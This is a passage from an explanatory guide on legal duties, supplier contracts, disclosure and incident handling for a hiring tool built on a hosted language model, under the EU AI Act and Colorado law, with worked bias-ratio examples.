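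## Finding the legal duties of each party before deployment

The laws that cover the hiring tool do not set a minimum ratio between groups' shortlist rates. They define roles and give each role a list of tasks, such as testing, documenting and warning. A party can find its tasks in six steps:

1. List the places where the product is on sale and where customers use its output, since either can bring a law into play.
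2. Classify the use. Hiring and lending carry more duties than drafting emails.
3. Give every party on the map a role under each law, based on what it does.
4. Look for anything that changes a role, such as a new brand name or a modification.
5. Write down each duty with the date on which it starts to apply.
6. Check whether the party that owes the duty can perform it alone and, if not, whose help it needs.

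The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who sells an AI system in the EU, wherever the seller is based, and to some foreign companies whose systems produce output that people use there. For example, a Canadian firm whose tool ranks applicants for a job in Lyon has to comply.

### Roles under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act treats models and systems separately. A *provider* develops a general-purpose model or an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. A *deployer* uses an AI system for anything other than a personal, non-professional purpose. These definitions appear in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act with this year's changes.

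In the invented case, the developer is the provider of a model, the hiring firm is the provider of a system, and the employer is the deployer. The hiring firm could easily mistake itself for a deployer because it deploys somebody else's model, and it would then look up a much shorter list of duties.

The Act's heaviest duties apply to *high-risk* systems. Its third annex lists high-risk uses, and Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives recruitment as one example. A listed system can be exempt if it does not materially influence decisions, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. But a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. The Act uses the definition of profiling in EU data-protection law, which includes automated processing that evaluates a person's likely performance at work. A tool that scores and ranks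 applicants does this, so it is high-risk.

The classification covers the whole system, so the firm could not avoid it by using the model only to extract facts and its own code to rank people.

The firm has more time to comply than it expected. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amending regulation, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), explains that compliance was harder than planned because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The changes took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated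 products.

The developer's duties started much earlier. Rules for providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025).

### What the developer owes the firm

Article 53 gives the provider of a general-purpose model four main duties: to keep technical documentation for regulators, to give information to companies that intend to build the model into their systems, to have a policy for complying with copyright law, and to publish a summary of the model's training content. Because of the second duty, the hiring firm can ask the developer for information about the model today. The employer has no such right against the developer because it does not build anything on the model.

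Developers of the most capable models have to do more. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (European Commission, 2025). The provider must then assess and reduce *systemic risks* throughout the model's life. These include large-scale effects on fundamental rights, but only if the risks are specific to high-impact capabilities. Researchers have found hiring bias in small models too, so a regulator would probably struggle to use this rule to make a developer repair the hiring gap.

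Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and each supplier of a model, tool or component to sign a written agreement. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. The hiring firm would need one agreement with the developer and another with the document reader's vendor. This rule is in the high-risk part of the Act, so the firm probably cannot insist on these agreements before December 2027.

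Open-source release removes some of the developer's duties. If a model qualifies, its provider doesn't have to keep the documentation for regulators or supply the information to companies that build on it. It must still have a copyright policy and a training summary. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

Many models that people call open would not qualify. The licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model, and the weights and information about the model's architecture and use must be public. The European Commission rules out licences that forbid commercial use or require a separate licence above a certain number of users. The provider also cannot charge for the model, for example by offering it only through its own paid platform. A licence may restrict dangerous uses if the restriction is proportionate and does not discriminate.

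Because of the exemption, if the hiring firm moves from a hosted model to a qualifying open one, it gains the ability to inspect and change the weights but loses its right to the developer's documentation. The firm can replace some of that information with its own tests, but tests cannot provide a description of the training data if the developer never released one.

The two articles are also poorly coordinated. Article 25 exempts the makers of open-source tools and components from signing written agreements, but expressly not the makers of general-purpose models. On a literal reading, the firm would need an agreement with the developer of an open-source model, who may not know that the firm exists.

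The hiring firm would owe the same duties even if it released its tool under an open-source licence, because the Act exempts most open-source AI systems but not high-risk ones.

### What the firm and the employer must do

As the provider of a high-risk system, the firm must identify foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, reduce them as far as technically feasible, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also test the tool before sale against measures and thresholds set in advance. The 1,000 pairs would be useful evidence, but only if the firm had decided beforehand how large a gap it would accept.

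Article 9 limits these duties to risks that the firm can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by providing technical information. A firm without access to the weights might argue that these duties don't cover the last 5.4 points of its hiring gap. The argument is weak if another model would have a smaller gap, since the choice of model is part of the design. It is much stronger if every available model has a similar gap, though the firm would still have to warn employers.

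The rules on data are harder to apply. Article 10 requires suitable training, validation and testing data, including a check for biases likely to lead to discrimination. If a system's development involves no training, only the testing data has to meet these requirements. It is unclear whether this exception covers the firm, which trained nothing itself but built its tool on a model that someone else trained. On a strict reading, the firm has to vouch for the model's training data, an enormous collection of text that it has never seen. On a lenient one, the firm is responsible only for its test data, and nobody has to check the model's training data for hiring bias, because Article 53 does not require the developer to do so. If the firm fine-tunes the model, the examples it uses clearly fall under Article 10.

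Testing for bias can require sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnic origin. The amended Act allows providers to process such data for this purpose under strict conditions, and now gives deployers a similar permission. The firm must show that artificial or anonymous data would not be enough, so it should first learn what it can from the matched pairs. It also must not pass the sensitive data to anyone else. A firm that uses a hosted model would therefore have to keep the group labels on its own computers and compare them with the scores afterwards.

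Article 26 gives the employer a shorter list of duties. The employer must follow the firm's instructions, assign trained people with real authority to oversee the tool, monitor how it works, and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system. If it has reason to think the tool presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must stop using it and inform the firm and the authorities. The employer must also ensure that the input data is relevant and representative "to the extent" that it controls the data. It must keep the tool's logs for at least six months if they are under its control, so it has none to keep if they are all on the hiring firm's servers.

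Public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, must also assess how such a system would affect fundamental rights before they use it. A city council that bought the hiring tool would have to do this, but most private employers would not.

Supervision is also divided. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union gave the Commission's AI Office sole authority over most systems built by the same company or group that made the underlying model. If the developer sold its own hiring tool, the AI Office would usually supervise both. A national authority supervises the independent firm's tool, while the Commission supervises the model. If the national authority traced the hiring gap to the model's weights, it could not order the developer to repair them under the model rules and would have to ask the Commission.

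The Act therefore gives the substantive work on hiring bias to the firm and mostly paperwork to the developer. This loosely resembles a safety floor for the practitioner alone, which can backfire in the model by Laufer and colleagues. However, the Act sets no numerical floor, and the documents it requires may help the firm demand a better AI model. A regulator should still watch whether developers do less about hiring bias once the firms' duties begin.

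### Acts that change a party's role

Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- makes a *substantial modification* to a high-risk system that remains high-risk;
- changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

The last of these could surprise an employer that has no hiring tool. Suppose a manager pastes 200 résumés into a general chat assistant and asks for the best ten. The assistant was not high-risk, but the employer has given it a high-risk purpose and now has a provider's duties. The employer has no test results or technical documentation, and probably doesn't know that its role has changed.

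The company that first sold the system then stops being the provider of that system, but it must help the new provider by handing over documentation, explaining known limitations and failures, and giving technical access for testing. It can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. The early proposal described by Kretschmer and colleagues would have required a developer to exclude such uses in good faith. The Act's exception does not mention what the company knows about its customers, so one sentence in the terms of service may be enough.

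A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in its original assessment and it either affects compliance or changes the tool's purpose. The firm's planning therefore affects who is responsible for the employer's settings. If the firm has assessed shortlists of 10% to 50%, an employer that chooses 10% is just using the tool. If the firm assessed only the default and left the other options switched on, it could argue that an employer that changed the setting had modified the tool. If that argument succeeded, a provider's duties would move to the employer, the party least able to perform them. A regulator could reply that the firm should have foreseen the use of a setting it supplied.

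If a developer makes an unplanned update to the weights of a hosted model, regulators seem unlikely to treat it as the provider of a hiring tool that another firm sells using that model, because a single update could then make the developer the provider of thousands of products. One could still argue that the developer becomes the provider, since Article 25 mentions any "other third-party". The firm would be safer to include model updates in its assessment and say how it will test them.

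A practitioner can even become the provider of the *model* without changing it. Suppose a developer supplies its model outside the EU and clearly forbids its use in the EU. If the hiring firm builds the model into a tool and sells the tool in the EU anyway, the guidelines treat the firm as the model's provider. The firm would then have to document a training process it knows nothing about, which is impossible, but it can avoid this duty by choosing a different model.

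### The one-third threshold

The usual way to become a model provider is to modify someone else's model. The Act does not specify how large the modification must be, but the European Commission counts the modifier as the provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing power used in the original training.

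Training a model takes roughly six operations per weight for each token of text, so the total is about

*C* = 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens. Suppose the hiring firm fine-tunes a model with 70 billion weights on 100 million tokens, or 50,000 applications of 2,000 tokens each. This takes

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (100 × 10⁶) = 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations.

If the original training took 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, roughly 80,000 times the compute the firm used for fine-tuning. To reach it with this model, the firm would have to train on almost eight trillion tokens, the equivalent of four billion applications.

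If a modifier neither knows nor can estimate how much computing power the developer used, the guidelines instead set the limit at a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. The firm would still use about 1/800 of the lower limit.

For the very largest models, this substitute gives modifiers a lower threshold than they would face if the training compute were known. If a developer used 10²⁶ operations and published the figure, the threshold for modifiers would be 3.3 × 10²⁵. If the developer kept it secret and nobody could estimate it, the threshold would be ten times lower, and a customer whose modification fell between the two thresholds could become a provider because the developer did not disclose the figure.

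A modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modified one does too, and the modifier takes on the corresponding duties. With hosted fine-tuning, it may be unclear who modified the model. According to the guidelines, control of the weights may be an important factor, which could make the host the modifier.

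The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. The guidelines describe the threshold for becoming a provider as mainly forward-looking and allow it to be changed as modifications grow.

### Does compute track risk?

The Commission justifies the threshold by arguing that a modification this large will probably change the model a great deal, in ways the original provider could not foresee. A relative limit also avoids penalising people who work on small models, where the same data takes less computing power. The rule is also easy to apply, so the hiring firm can quickly work out that it is not a model provider, without a lawyer and without guessing how dangerous its changes are.

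But small modifications can have large effects. Cao and colleagues found that adapters trained on ordinary data made Llama-3.1-8B much more likely to comply with harmful requests, and such training uses a tiny fraction of the original computing power. A relative threshold also allows larger modifications as models grow. Somebody could add 3 × 10²⁵ operations to a model trained with 10²⁶ and stay below the threshold, although that is three times the amount at which the Act presumes a new model has high-impact capabilities.

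Hacker and Holweg give several examples of customised models going wrong, and none of the harms depends on the amount of computing power used. A fine-tuned model falsely accuses a law professor of misconduct because its new data contains similar news stories. A maintenance assistant endangers workers by retrieving out-of-date manuals, which involves no training. A car insurance chatbot discriminates because it learned from biased company records.

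Hacker and Holweg propose a hybrid test that keeps a compute threshold and adds *consequence scanning*, a structured search for risks that the modification creates or makes worse. They would combine this with an engineering method that ranks possible failures by severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. The hiring gap would score high on difficulty of detection, since no single decision reveals it. They would also simplify compliance for small firms without reducing their liability, and set up a database of models and modifications.

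The hybrid test comes closer to measuring what matters, but it is less predictable. Two firms could assess the same change and reach different conclusions, and each would have a reason to find that it had created no new risk.

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* compares three policies for risky modifications. Governments could place duties directly on those who modify models, perhaps only those most likely to create unacceptable risks, but there are many such parties and some cannot test the modified model properly. Governments could instead make the original developer guard against risky modifications, for example by limiting what customers can change. Developers usually have the money and expertise to do this, but they can't predict every modification and might restrict harmless ones to protect themselves. The mildest policy is to issue voluntary guidance and clarify how existing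 injury law applies, which keeps regulation narrow but may not be enough.

The paper recommends starting with guidance for both original developers and modifiers. It also recommends that any rules for original developers cover the risks of modification, and that modifiers be given targeted duties if they can still raise risk to an unacceptable level.

The best policy probably depends on how the developer releases the model. A duty to prevent dangerous changes makes sense for the original developer when it hosts fine-tuning, because it can check every job. Once the weights are public, that duty has to fall on whoever makes the changes.

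The firm owes a high-risk provider's duties because its product is used for hiring, whether it fine-tunes the model heavily or not at all. The one-third threshold leaves a gap when a modified model has no use listed as high-risk. Someone who fine-tunes a general chatbot below that threshold, accidentally weakens its refusals and publishes the weights could owe neither a high-risk provider's duties nor those of a general-purpose model provider.

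### Colorado's two laws

Colorado has passed two laws that separate developers from deployers, but the duties attached to those roles differ. The first, signed in May 2024, would have required action to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Its start date moved from February to 30 June 2026. On 14 May 2026, the governor signed a replacement that drops this duty (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026) attributes the change to complaints from the federal government and industry.

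The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaces the 2024 act on 1 January 2027, which appears to leave the old act in effect for six months after its start date. Lawyers nonetheless usually describe the old act as repealed before it took effect. The gap has had little practical effect. The attorney general confirmed that the state would not enforce the original law over the summer while the new one was pending, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*.

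As of early December 2026, Colorado is not yet applying the new duties to anyone, although its ordinary discrimination law still covers employers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) noted in May that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the January start.

The new law covers technology that materially influences important decisions about people, including those about jobs. It covers the hiring tool because it explicitly includes rankings and scores and protects job applicants who live in Colorado. It does not cover software that only organises information for a human reviewer without producing a score, ranking or recommendation. Unlike in the EU, the firm could therefore avoid the law by redesigning its product.

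Under this law, the hiring firm is a developer because it sells the tool, and the employer is the deployer. The company that trained the model counts as a developer only if it designed, marketed or contracted for the model to be part of such a tool. Even then, it has no duties if the hiring firm built the model into the tool without the model company's "actual knowledge". A model company is therefore in a better legal position if it never asks what its customers are building. The EU's documentation duty does not depend on such knowledge.

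The firm must give employers a description of the tool's intended uses, known limitations and categories of training data, along with instructions for monitoring and human review. It must also announce updates likely to change the tool's results. Employers must tell applicants about the tool in advance and, within 30 days of a rejection, explain the tool's role and how to request details such as its version and the data it used. The applicant can ask the employer to correct wrong data and to have a person reconsider the decision, as far as this is commercially reasonable. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties and, until 2030, must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation first.

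To avoid requiring the impossible, the law obliges the firm to describe the training data only "to the extent known", and the employer to pass on only what it receives from the firm. These limits can leave the applicant with very little information. Suppose the model company does not know about the hiring tool and so owes nothing. The firm then knows nothing about the model's training data, and neither the employer nor the applicant receives a description of it, even though everyone has obeyed the law.

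### Classifying the hiring tool

The table applies the last of the six steps to each party.

| Party | Role under the EU AI Act | Role in Colorado from January 2027 | Duty it may be unable to perform alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Provider of a general-purpose model | Developer if it offers the model for such tools and knows about this one; otherwise none | None of its documentation duties |
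| Document reader's vendor | Supplier to a high-risk system | Developer on the same conditions | Signing an agreement that covers its subcontractor's model |
| Hiring firm | Provider of a high-risk system | Developer | EU: vouching for the model's training data. Colorado: announcing model updates |
| Employer | Deployer | Deployer | Overseeing scores whose basis it cannot see |

Updates are a problem for the firm in Colorado because the law requires a developer to notify deployers, meaning the employers that use the tool. It does not require the model company to notify the firm in the middle, even if the company counts as a developer. The firm still has to announce changes that it reasonably should know about, so it would do well to run its pairs regularly rather than wait to be told.

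In the EU, the written agreement is the firm's main way to meet duties that it cannot perform alone. The firm should ask for one well before December 2027, while it still has time to change models. If the developer refuses, the firm still has the duties of a provider of a high-risk system. It would have to find a supplier that will help, or keep the tool off the EU market.

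## Getting information and commitments from the developer

The written agreement that EU law will require gives the hiring firm a reason to work out what it needs from the developer. The firm would need much of this even without the law, because a firm that cannot change the model depends on the developer for things it would otherwise do or find out itself.

### What to ask for

A firm with hosted access needs a commitment from the developer for each thing it could do itself if it had the weights, and some way to check that the developer keeps each commitment.

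| Commitment | What it replaces | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Test results for the intended use | Inspecting the model and its training | Ask for the test prompts and rerun some on the same version |
| A list of known faults | Seeing what the developer's engineers have found | Try to reproduce a listed fault; see whether a fault the firm reported appears in the next list |
| Fixed, dated versions | Keeping a copy of the weights | Score the same applications every week and compare |
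| Notice of changes and retirement | Deciding when to update | Compare the announcements with the changes that the firm's own tests detect |
| A channel for reporting faults, with a deadline for reply | Repairing the model | Send a fault that anyone can reproduce, and time the reply |
| Logs | Running the servers | Match the developer's records for one day against the firm's own |
| Cover for certain losses | Preventing the loss | Apply the wording, exclusions included, to an imagined claim |

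The hiring firm learns almost nothing from a developer's statement that it "tests for bias". The firm needs to ask for shortlist rates by group for a named version of the model, tested with a realistic job description and a limit on the shortlist, such as the top 10% of candidates. These conditions matter because Karvonen and Marks found large gaps between groups only after they added details like these.

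The firm can reasonably ask the developer to reply to a fault report by a deadline, confirming whether it can reproduce the fault and what it plans to do. A deadline for the repair is probably too much to ask, since the developer may not know how to fix the fault. The firm can log its own prompts and scores, but only the developer knows which version of the model produced an answer and whether one of its filters affected the answer.

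### What two large developers promise

The table compares the terms that OpenAI and Anthropic publish for business customers. Its sources are the May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement and its *Service terms* as updated on 13 November 2026, and Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*.

| Point | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges whether outputs suit the use | Customer | Customer, who must also decide when a person should review them |
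| Quality of the service | Matches its documentation in all material respects; otherwise "as is", with no promise to correct defects | "As is" |
| Notice of updates | Email if an update materially reduces functionality | No specific promise in the main terms |
| Claims by outsiders that the developer covers | Intellectual property only | Intellectual property only |
| Claims by outsiders that the customer covers | Those related to its application, its content or a breach of the terms | Those related to its inputs or to forbidden uses |
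| Limit on most other losses | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees |

OpenAI's promise that its service will match the documentation may be the most useful entry for a practitioner. If the documentation gave shortlist rates for a dated version, a customer who measured very different rates could at least argue that OpenAI had broken its promise. The customer should therefore try to get test results into the documentation, because the promise might not cover the same figures in a sales email.

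The promise about updates gives customers limited protection. A customer who receives the email has five business days to decide whether to leave, and must then give 30 days' notice. When the agreement ends, the customer owes any unpaid part of a minimum spending commitment, unless the customer is ending it for cause. An update that widens a hiring gap may not trigger the email, since the model still returns scores. Anthropic's customers can leave at any time by giving notice, but Anthropic can also end the agreement on 30 days' notice without giving a reason.

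Neither developer's cover for outside claims would help with a biased ranking, because a score of 62 doesn't infringe copyright. Even for copyright claims, OpenAI lists six exclusions. One applies when the customer modifies an output or combines it with other companies' products, which, read literally, could exclude much of what practitioners build. The customer's promise to cover OpenAI is broader. If a rejected applicant sued OpenAI over the hiring tool, the firm might have to pay for OpenAI's defence and any damages, and the limit of 12 months' fees would not apply to that payment. Under Anthropic's terms, the result might depend on whether a claim about a ranked résumé is "related to" the customer's inputs.

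That limit can be very low. The firm's 1,000 test pairs cost $28 at the prices used earlier, or 1.4 cents per application. At that price, ranking 500,000 applications a year would cost $7,000, which is usually the most the firm could recover from the developer, however much business it loses. Both sets of terms also exclude lost profits in most cases.

Developers can get information from their customers more easily than customers can get it from them. Anthropic requires customers to answer reasonable questions about their identity and how they use the service, but its main terms give customers no matching right to ask how the model behaves. OpenAI will give a customer its latest audit report once a year on request, but the audits cover security, not fairness. Its agreement also bars either party from making public statements about their relationship without written permission, so a hiring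 firm might need permission to publish the name of its model supplier.

Customers get the clearest commitment on model retirement. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. Requests to the model fail once it is retired. Anthropic emails customers who use the model through its own service, but tells those on cloud platforms to check which dates apply to them. The cloud company DigitalOcean reserves the right to change its notice periods to match those of developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic has warned that models awaiting retirement are likely to be less reliable than current ones, so a version that doesn't change may still become less reliable to use.

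A company between the developer and the customer has to pass these notices on. Make, which sells software that automates office tasks, told customers in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any automation using Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4 would fail after that date, and which models to switch to. The hiring firm would owe employers a similar warning, along with the results of running its pairs on the replacement, since a replacement that runs without errors can still rank people differently.

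### Why passing information along is not enough

Even if every supplier is honest and careful, the firm may be unable to explain its tool by combining what they tell it. Hopkins and colleagues show this for a hiring tool that uses several companies' models. They use a common kind of explanation, which estimates how much a slight change in each fact about an applicant would change the output. The company that runs the tool can't examine its suppliers' models, so each supplier explains its own step and the company multiplies the explanations together.

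Suppose one more year of experience raises a supplier's experience rating by 0.8, and each unit of that rating raises the final score by 3. An extra year therefore adds 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 points to the final score. If both companies' estimates are 10% too high, the firm will calculate 0.88 × 3.3, or about 2.9 points, which is 21% too high. With five steps, each overestimated by 10%, the result would be 61% too high.

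Real errors go in both directions, so the theorem deals with their average squared size. For *d* components in a single line, let *u* be the error in the explanation of the component furthest upstream, and *e* the error in the combined explanation of the whole tool. Then

*e* ≤ *C*ᵈ⁻¹*u* + *K*(1 + *C* + … + *C*ᵈ⁻²).

At each step, a company multiplies the explanation it receives by its own. This scales the error it inherits by up to *C* and adds up to *K* of new error from its own estimate. Repeating the step *d* − 1 times gives the formula. *C* depends on how strongly each component reacts to its inputs and how noisy the estimates are.

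If *u* and *K* are both 0.01 and *C* is 2, the bound is 0.01 for one component, 0.03 for two, 0.07 for three and 0.31 for five. It grows exponentially with the length of the chain only because *C* is greater than 1. If *C* were 0.5, the bound would never exceed 0.02. The proof also assumes that the estimation errors average zero, that each company's errors are independent of those upstream, and that every component responds smoothly to tiny changes. The last assumption fits a language model poorly, because nobody can change a word in a résumé by a tiny amount.

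Hopkins and colleagues also simulated branching chains, in which each model received the outputs of several others. The models were small neural networks, and the data were invented cases with 12 features each. In each of 50 trials, the researchers explained 100 cases both by probing the whole system directly and by combining the explanations of its parts.

The two explanations differed more in direction as chains grew longer or wider. The researchers also measured how far a person would have to move in the direction an explanation indicated before the decision changed, and this distance was consistently longer with the combined explanation. A rejected applicant who followed the combined explanation might spend a year gaining a qualification that helped less than another would have.

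The simulation supports the direction of the theorem but does not indicate how large the error would be in a real product. It included no language models or real suppliers. The networks did not need to predict well, and Hopkins and colleagues note that untrained ones would have worked.

Hopkins and colleagues conclude that a government that requires explanations should either keep chains short and narrow or demand more accurate explanations from suppliers as chains grow. The hiring firm can also probe the finished tool. They assume that companies will avoid this because one explanation can take hundreds or thousands of queries. At 1.4 cents per query, 1,000 queries cost $14, which is too much for every rejection but affordable when an applicant complains. Testing with the 1,000 pairs avoids the problem in the same way, because it measures the assembled tool and doesn't rely on anyone's account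 of its parts.

### How much developers disclose

The best public measure of disclosure is an annual index that scores developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on the main model each offered in May 2025. The average was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

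The 2024 average was 58, but the two figures are hard to compare because only nine indicators stayed the same, many of the others became stricter, and the set of companies changed. Seven companies submitted their own reports, down from 14 the year before, and the researchers had to gather information on the other six themselves. Some of the decline is real, since a few companies stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before.

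The results for particular indicators are more useful to a practitioner than the totals.

| What the developer discloses | Companies out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Terms of use | 13 |
| A change log | 13 |
| Results of capability tests at release | 12 |
| Rules for numbering and retiring versions | At most 7 |
| Results of risk tests at release | 4 |
| Evidence that its safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating its risk tests | 1 |
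| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |

Companies disclose what helps them sell, but much less of what the hiring firm would need to judge a risk. Wan and colleagues suggest that publishing risk results could expose a company to lawsuits, whereas good capability results attract customers. The index also measures only whether a company discloses something, so a company can earn the point for a change log that doesn't mention anything that affects hiring scores.

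Two findings should encourage a firm to ask for more. The three highest scorers (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) sell mainly to businesses, which have a stronger reason than consumers to ask where a model's data came from and how the developer tested it. When the researchers sent companies their draft scores, the companies on average clarified, corrected or added information on about 19 indicators, and their scores rose by nearly 10 points. Some of this information already existed but had not reached the people asking for it.

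Developers are missing information too. IBM and Writer reported that they lack details from deploying companies about how much people use their models and for what. The hiring firm could offer its test results in exchange for the developer's.

### What practitioners do with the information

Better documentation helps only if practitioners use it when they choose a model. For *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people who build software on existing models, surveyed 86 others and classified 874 cases from a public database of AI incidents.

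In the survey, most respondents rated the content of fine-tuning data (97%), the original training data (96%), and harmful, biased or inappropriate outputs (78%) as very or extremely important. The interviews suggest that people do much less about these safety concerns at the start of a project than later. Only five of the 18 interviewees described looking into a model's safety information at the start, three examining the data, and three working out which subjects would be sensitive for their users. Fourteen described testing the model's safety later on. Eight relied on the companies that supplied their models to follow good practice.

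The evidence for weak preparation is more limited than the study's size suggests. The survey asked only about practices that at least half the interviewees had mentioned, so it left out all three early practices. The finding therefore depends on 18 interviews, and an interviewee who didn't mention reading a model's documentation may still have read it. Gao, Lin and colleagues recruited most interviewees through the model-sharing site Hugging Face, so the results may not apply to firms that use only hosted models.

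The later testing also varied in quality. One interviewee asked the model a few randomly chosen questions and checked that the answers looked safe, while others combined automatic measures with human review. Collecting users' feedback on safety was the least common practice in the survey, averaging 2.86 on a four-point scale.

In the incident database, 50.3% of cases involved an unreliable model, 32.4% harmful, biased or inappropriate output, and 30.9% irresponsible or unintended use, including excessive trust in the output. (A case could belong to several categories.) Yet the survey respondents rated irresponsible use as the least important of their concerns. This comparison can't show that poor preparation caused the incidents, because the database covers all kinds of AI, including self-driving cars, and the interviewees did not necessarily build any of the systems in it.

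Practitioners put some of the blame on suppliers. They agreed most strongly that poor documentation and lack of staff were challenges, with both scoring 4.26 out of 5. One interviewee complained that public test results often covered different tasks from the one at hand. The hiring firm would have the same complaint about a model with excellent scores in mathematics and no published results on résumés.

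Weak preparation also hurts a small firm because the firm has the most bargaining power before it commits to a model, when it can still choose a competitor's. Once it has written its prompts, tested its tool and signed up employers, switching becomes expensive, and the developer has less reason to answer its questions.

### An update that nobody announced

Suppose the hiring firm's software always requests the developer's current model instead of a dated version, and the developer replaces that model without telling anyone. On the 1,000 pairs, group A's count stays at 300 and group B's falls from 246 to 222, so the ratio falls from 0.82 to 0.74.

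The firm again needs the paired test to check whether the drop is more than chance. If 42 of the group B applications lost their places and 18 gained one, McNemar's statistic is (42 − 18 − 1)²/(42 + 18), or 8.8, well above the usual threshold of 3.84.

The firm runs its pairs once a month and discovers the drop four weeks after the update. If 5,000 applicants from group B went through the tool in that time, and were shortlisted at the same rate as the test applications, about 120 fewer of them reached a shortlist than would have before the update.

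A fixed version would have prevented this. The tool would have kept its old model until the firm chose to switch, and the firm could have tested the new one first. The protection lasts only until the developer retires the old version, but 60 days is enough time to run the pairs on several replacements.

Advance notice would have worked nearly as well if the firm could also have tried the new model before the update. Notice on the day of the update would not have prevented the drop, but the firm could have found it within a day or two. A promise to announce only reduced functionality would probably have failed, because the developer could not have known the firm's ratio.

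The developer's own hiring test might have caught the change before release if it used realistic prompts. A public list of known faults would have helped only if someone had already found this one. Suppose another hiring firm noticed the drop on the third day and reported it. If the developer had to reply within five working days and add confirmed faults to the list, the first firm could have learned of the problem almost three weeks earlier.

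Logs would let the firm remedy the harm afterwards, though they would not have prevented it. If they record which version scored each applicant, and the old version still exists, the firm can rerun the affected applications on it and ask employers to reconsider those who would have made the shortlist. Cover for losses would come last. It would pay for some of this work and give the developer a financial reason to announce the next update.

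### When the terms are not negotiable

A small customer usually has to accept a developer's published terms, so its main decision is whose to accept. For the hiring tool, dated versions and a long notice period before retirement matter more than a slightly better model. If no hosted service offers them, the firm can switch to a model with open weights.

The firm can still put its questions in writing before it signs. The developer's support team may answer a question about hiring tests even if its lawyers would never add a clause about them to the contract. The firm should keep any reply, including a refusal, as a record of what it asked and what the developer declined to tell it.

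After signing, the firm can make up for some missing commitments by running its own tests. Running the 1,000 pairs every week would cost about $1,460 a year in model fees. The firm could also score the same 50 applications every morning, for 70 cents a day. Fifty applications are too few to measure a gap between groups, but an unusual shift in their scores would suggest that the model had changed and that the firm should run the full test that day.

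The firm also needs an alternative when a test fails. It can keep a second developer's model ready, with its own tested prompt and cut-off, so that switching takes hours instead of months. This adds work to every change to the tool, but it also makes the firm's threat to leave believable.

Customers can also act together. Twenty hiring firms could agree on one set of test applications, pay an outside tester to run it on every new version of the model, and send the developer a single report. A developer that ignores one small customer's complaint has more reason to answer 20 customers, especially if its competitors receive the same report.

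Finally, the firm should promise employers only what it can deliver. If the developer can change the model overnight, the firm can't guarantee a ratio of 0.82, but it can promise to test every week, to tell employers within two working days if the ratio falls below 0.80, and to stop ranking applicants with that version until the ratio recovers. With those promises in place, the fall to 0.74 would have affected applicants for about a week and a half at most.

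## Deciding who answers and who pays after harm

The hiring firm took four weeks to notice the update that cut its tool's ratio to 0.74, and 5,000 applicants from group B went through the tool in that time. Of the test applications, 4.2% lost a place on the shortlist and 1.8% gained one. If the same rates applied to the 5,000 applicants, the group would have lost a net 120 places, but about 210 people would have reason to complain because they lost a place, while about 90 gained one.

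The firm's first steps affect whether anyone can later work out who was responsible. A sensible order is:

1. Stop the harm by switching to the tested fallback model or by not ranking anyone.
2. Preserve the records, and ask the developer in writing to keep both versions of the model and its logs.
3. Reproduce the fault with and without the firm's own layers.
4. Ask who could have prevented it, and when.
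5. Settle the remedy for the applicants, then each company's share of the cost.

An emergency fix can overwrite evidence, so the firm should copy its prompt and settings before it changes anything. It should also urgently ask the developer to preserve the model, because the firm cannot save a copy of a hosted model itself.

### Reproducing the fault

To find out what the update changed, the firm runs its 1,000 pairs on both versions of the model. It uses its original prompt first, then the full product with the added fairness instruction. Suppose the ratios are as follows.

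| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Full product | 0.82 | 0.74 |

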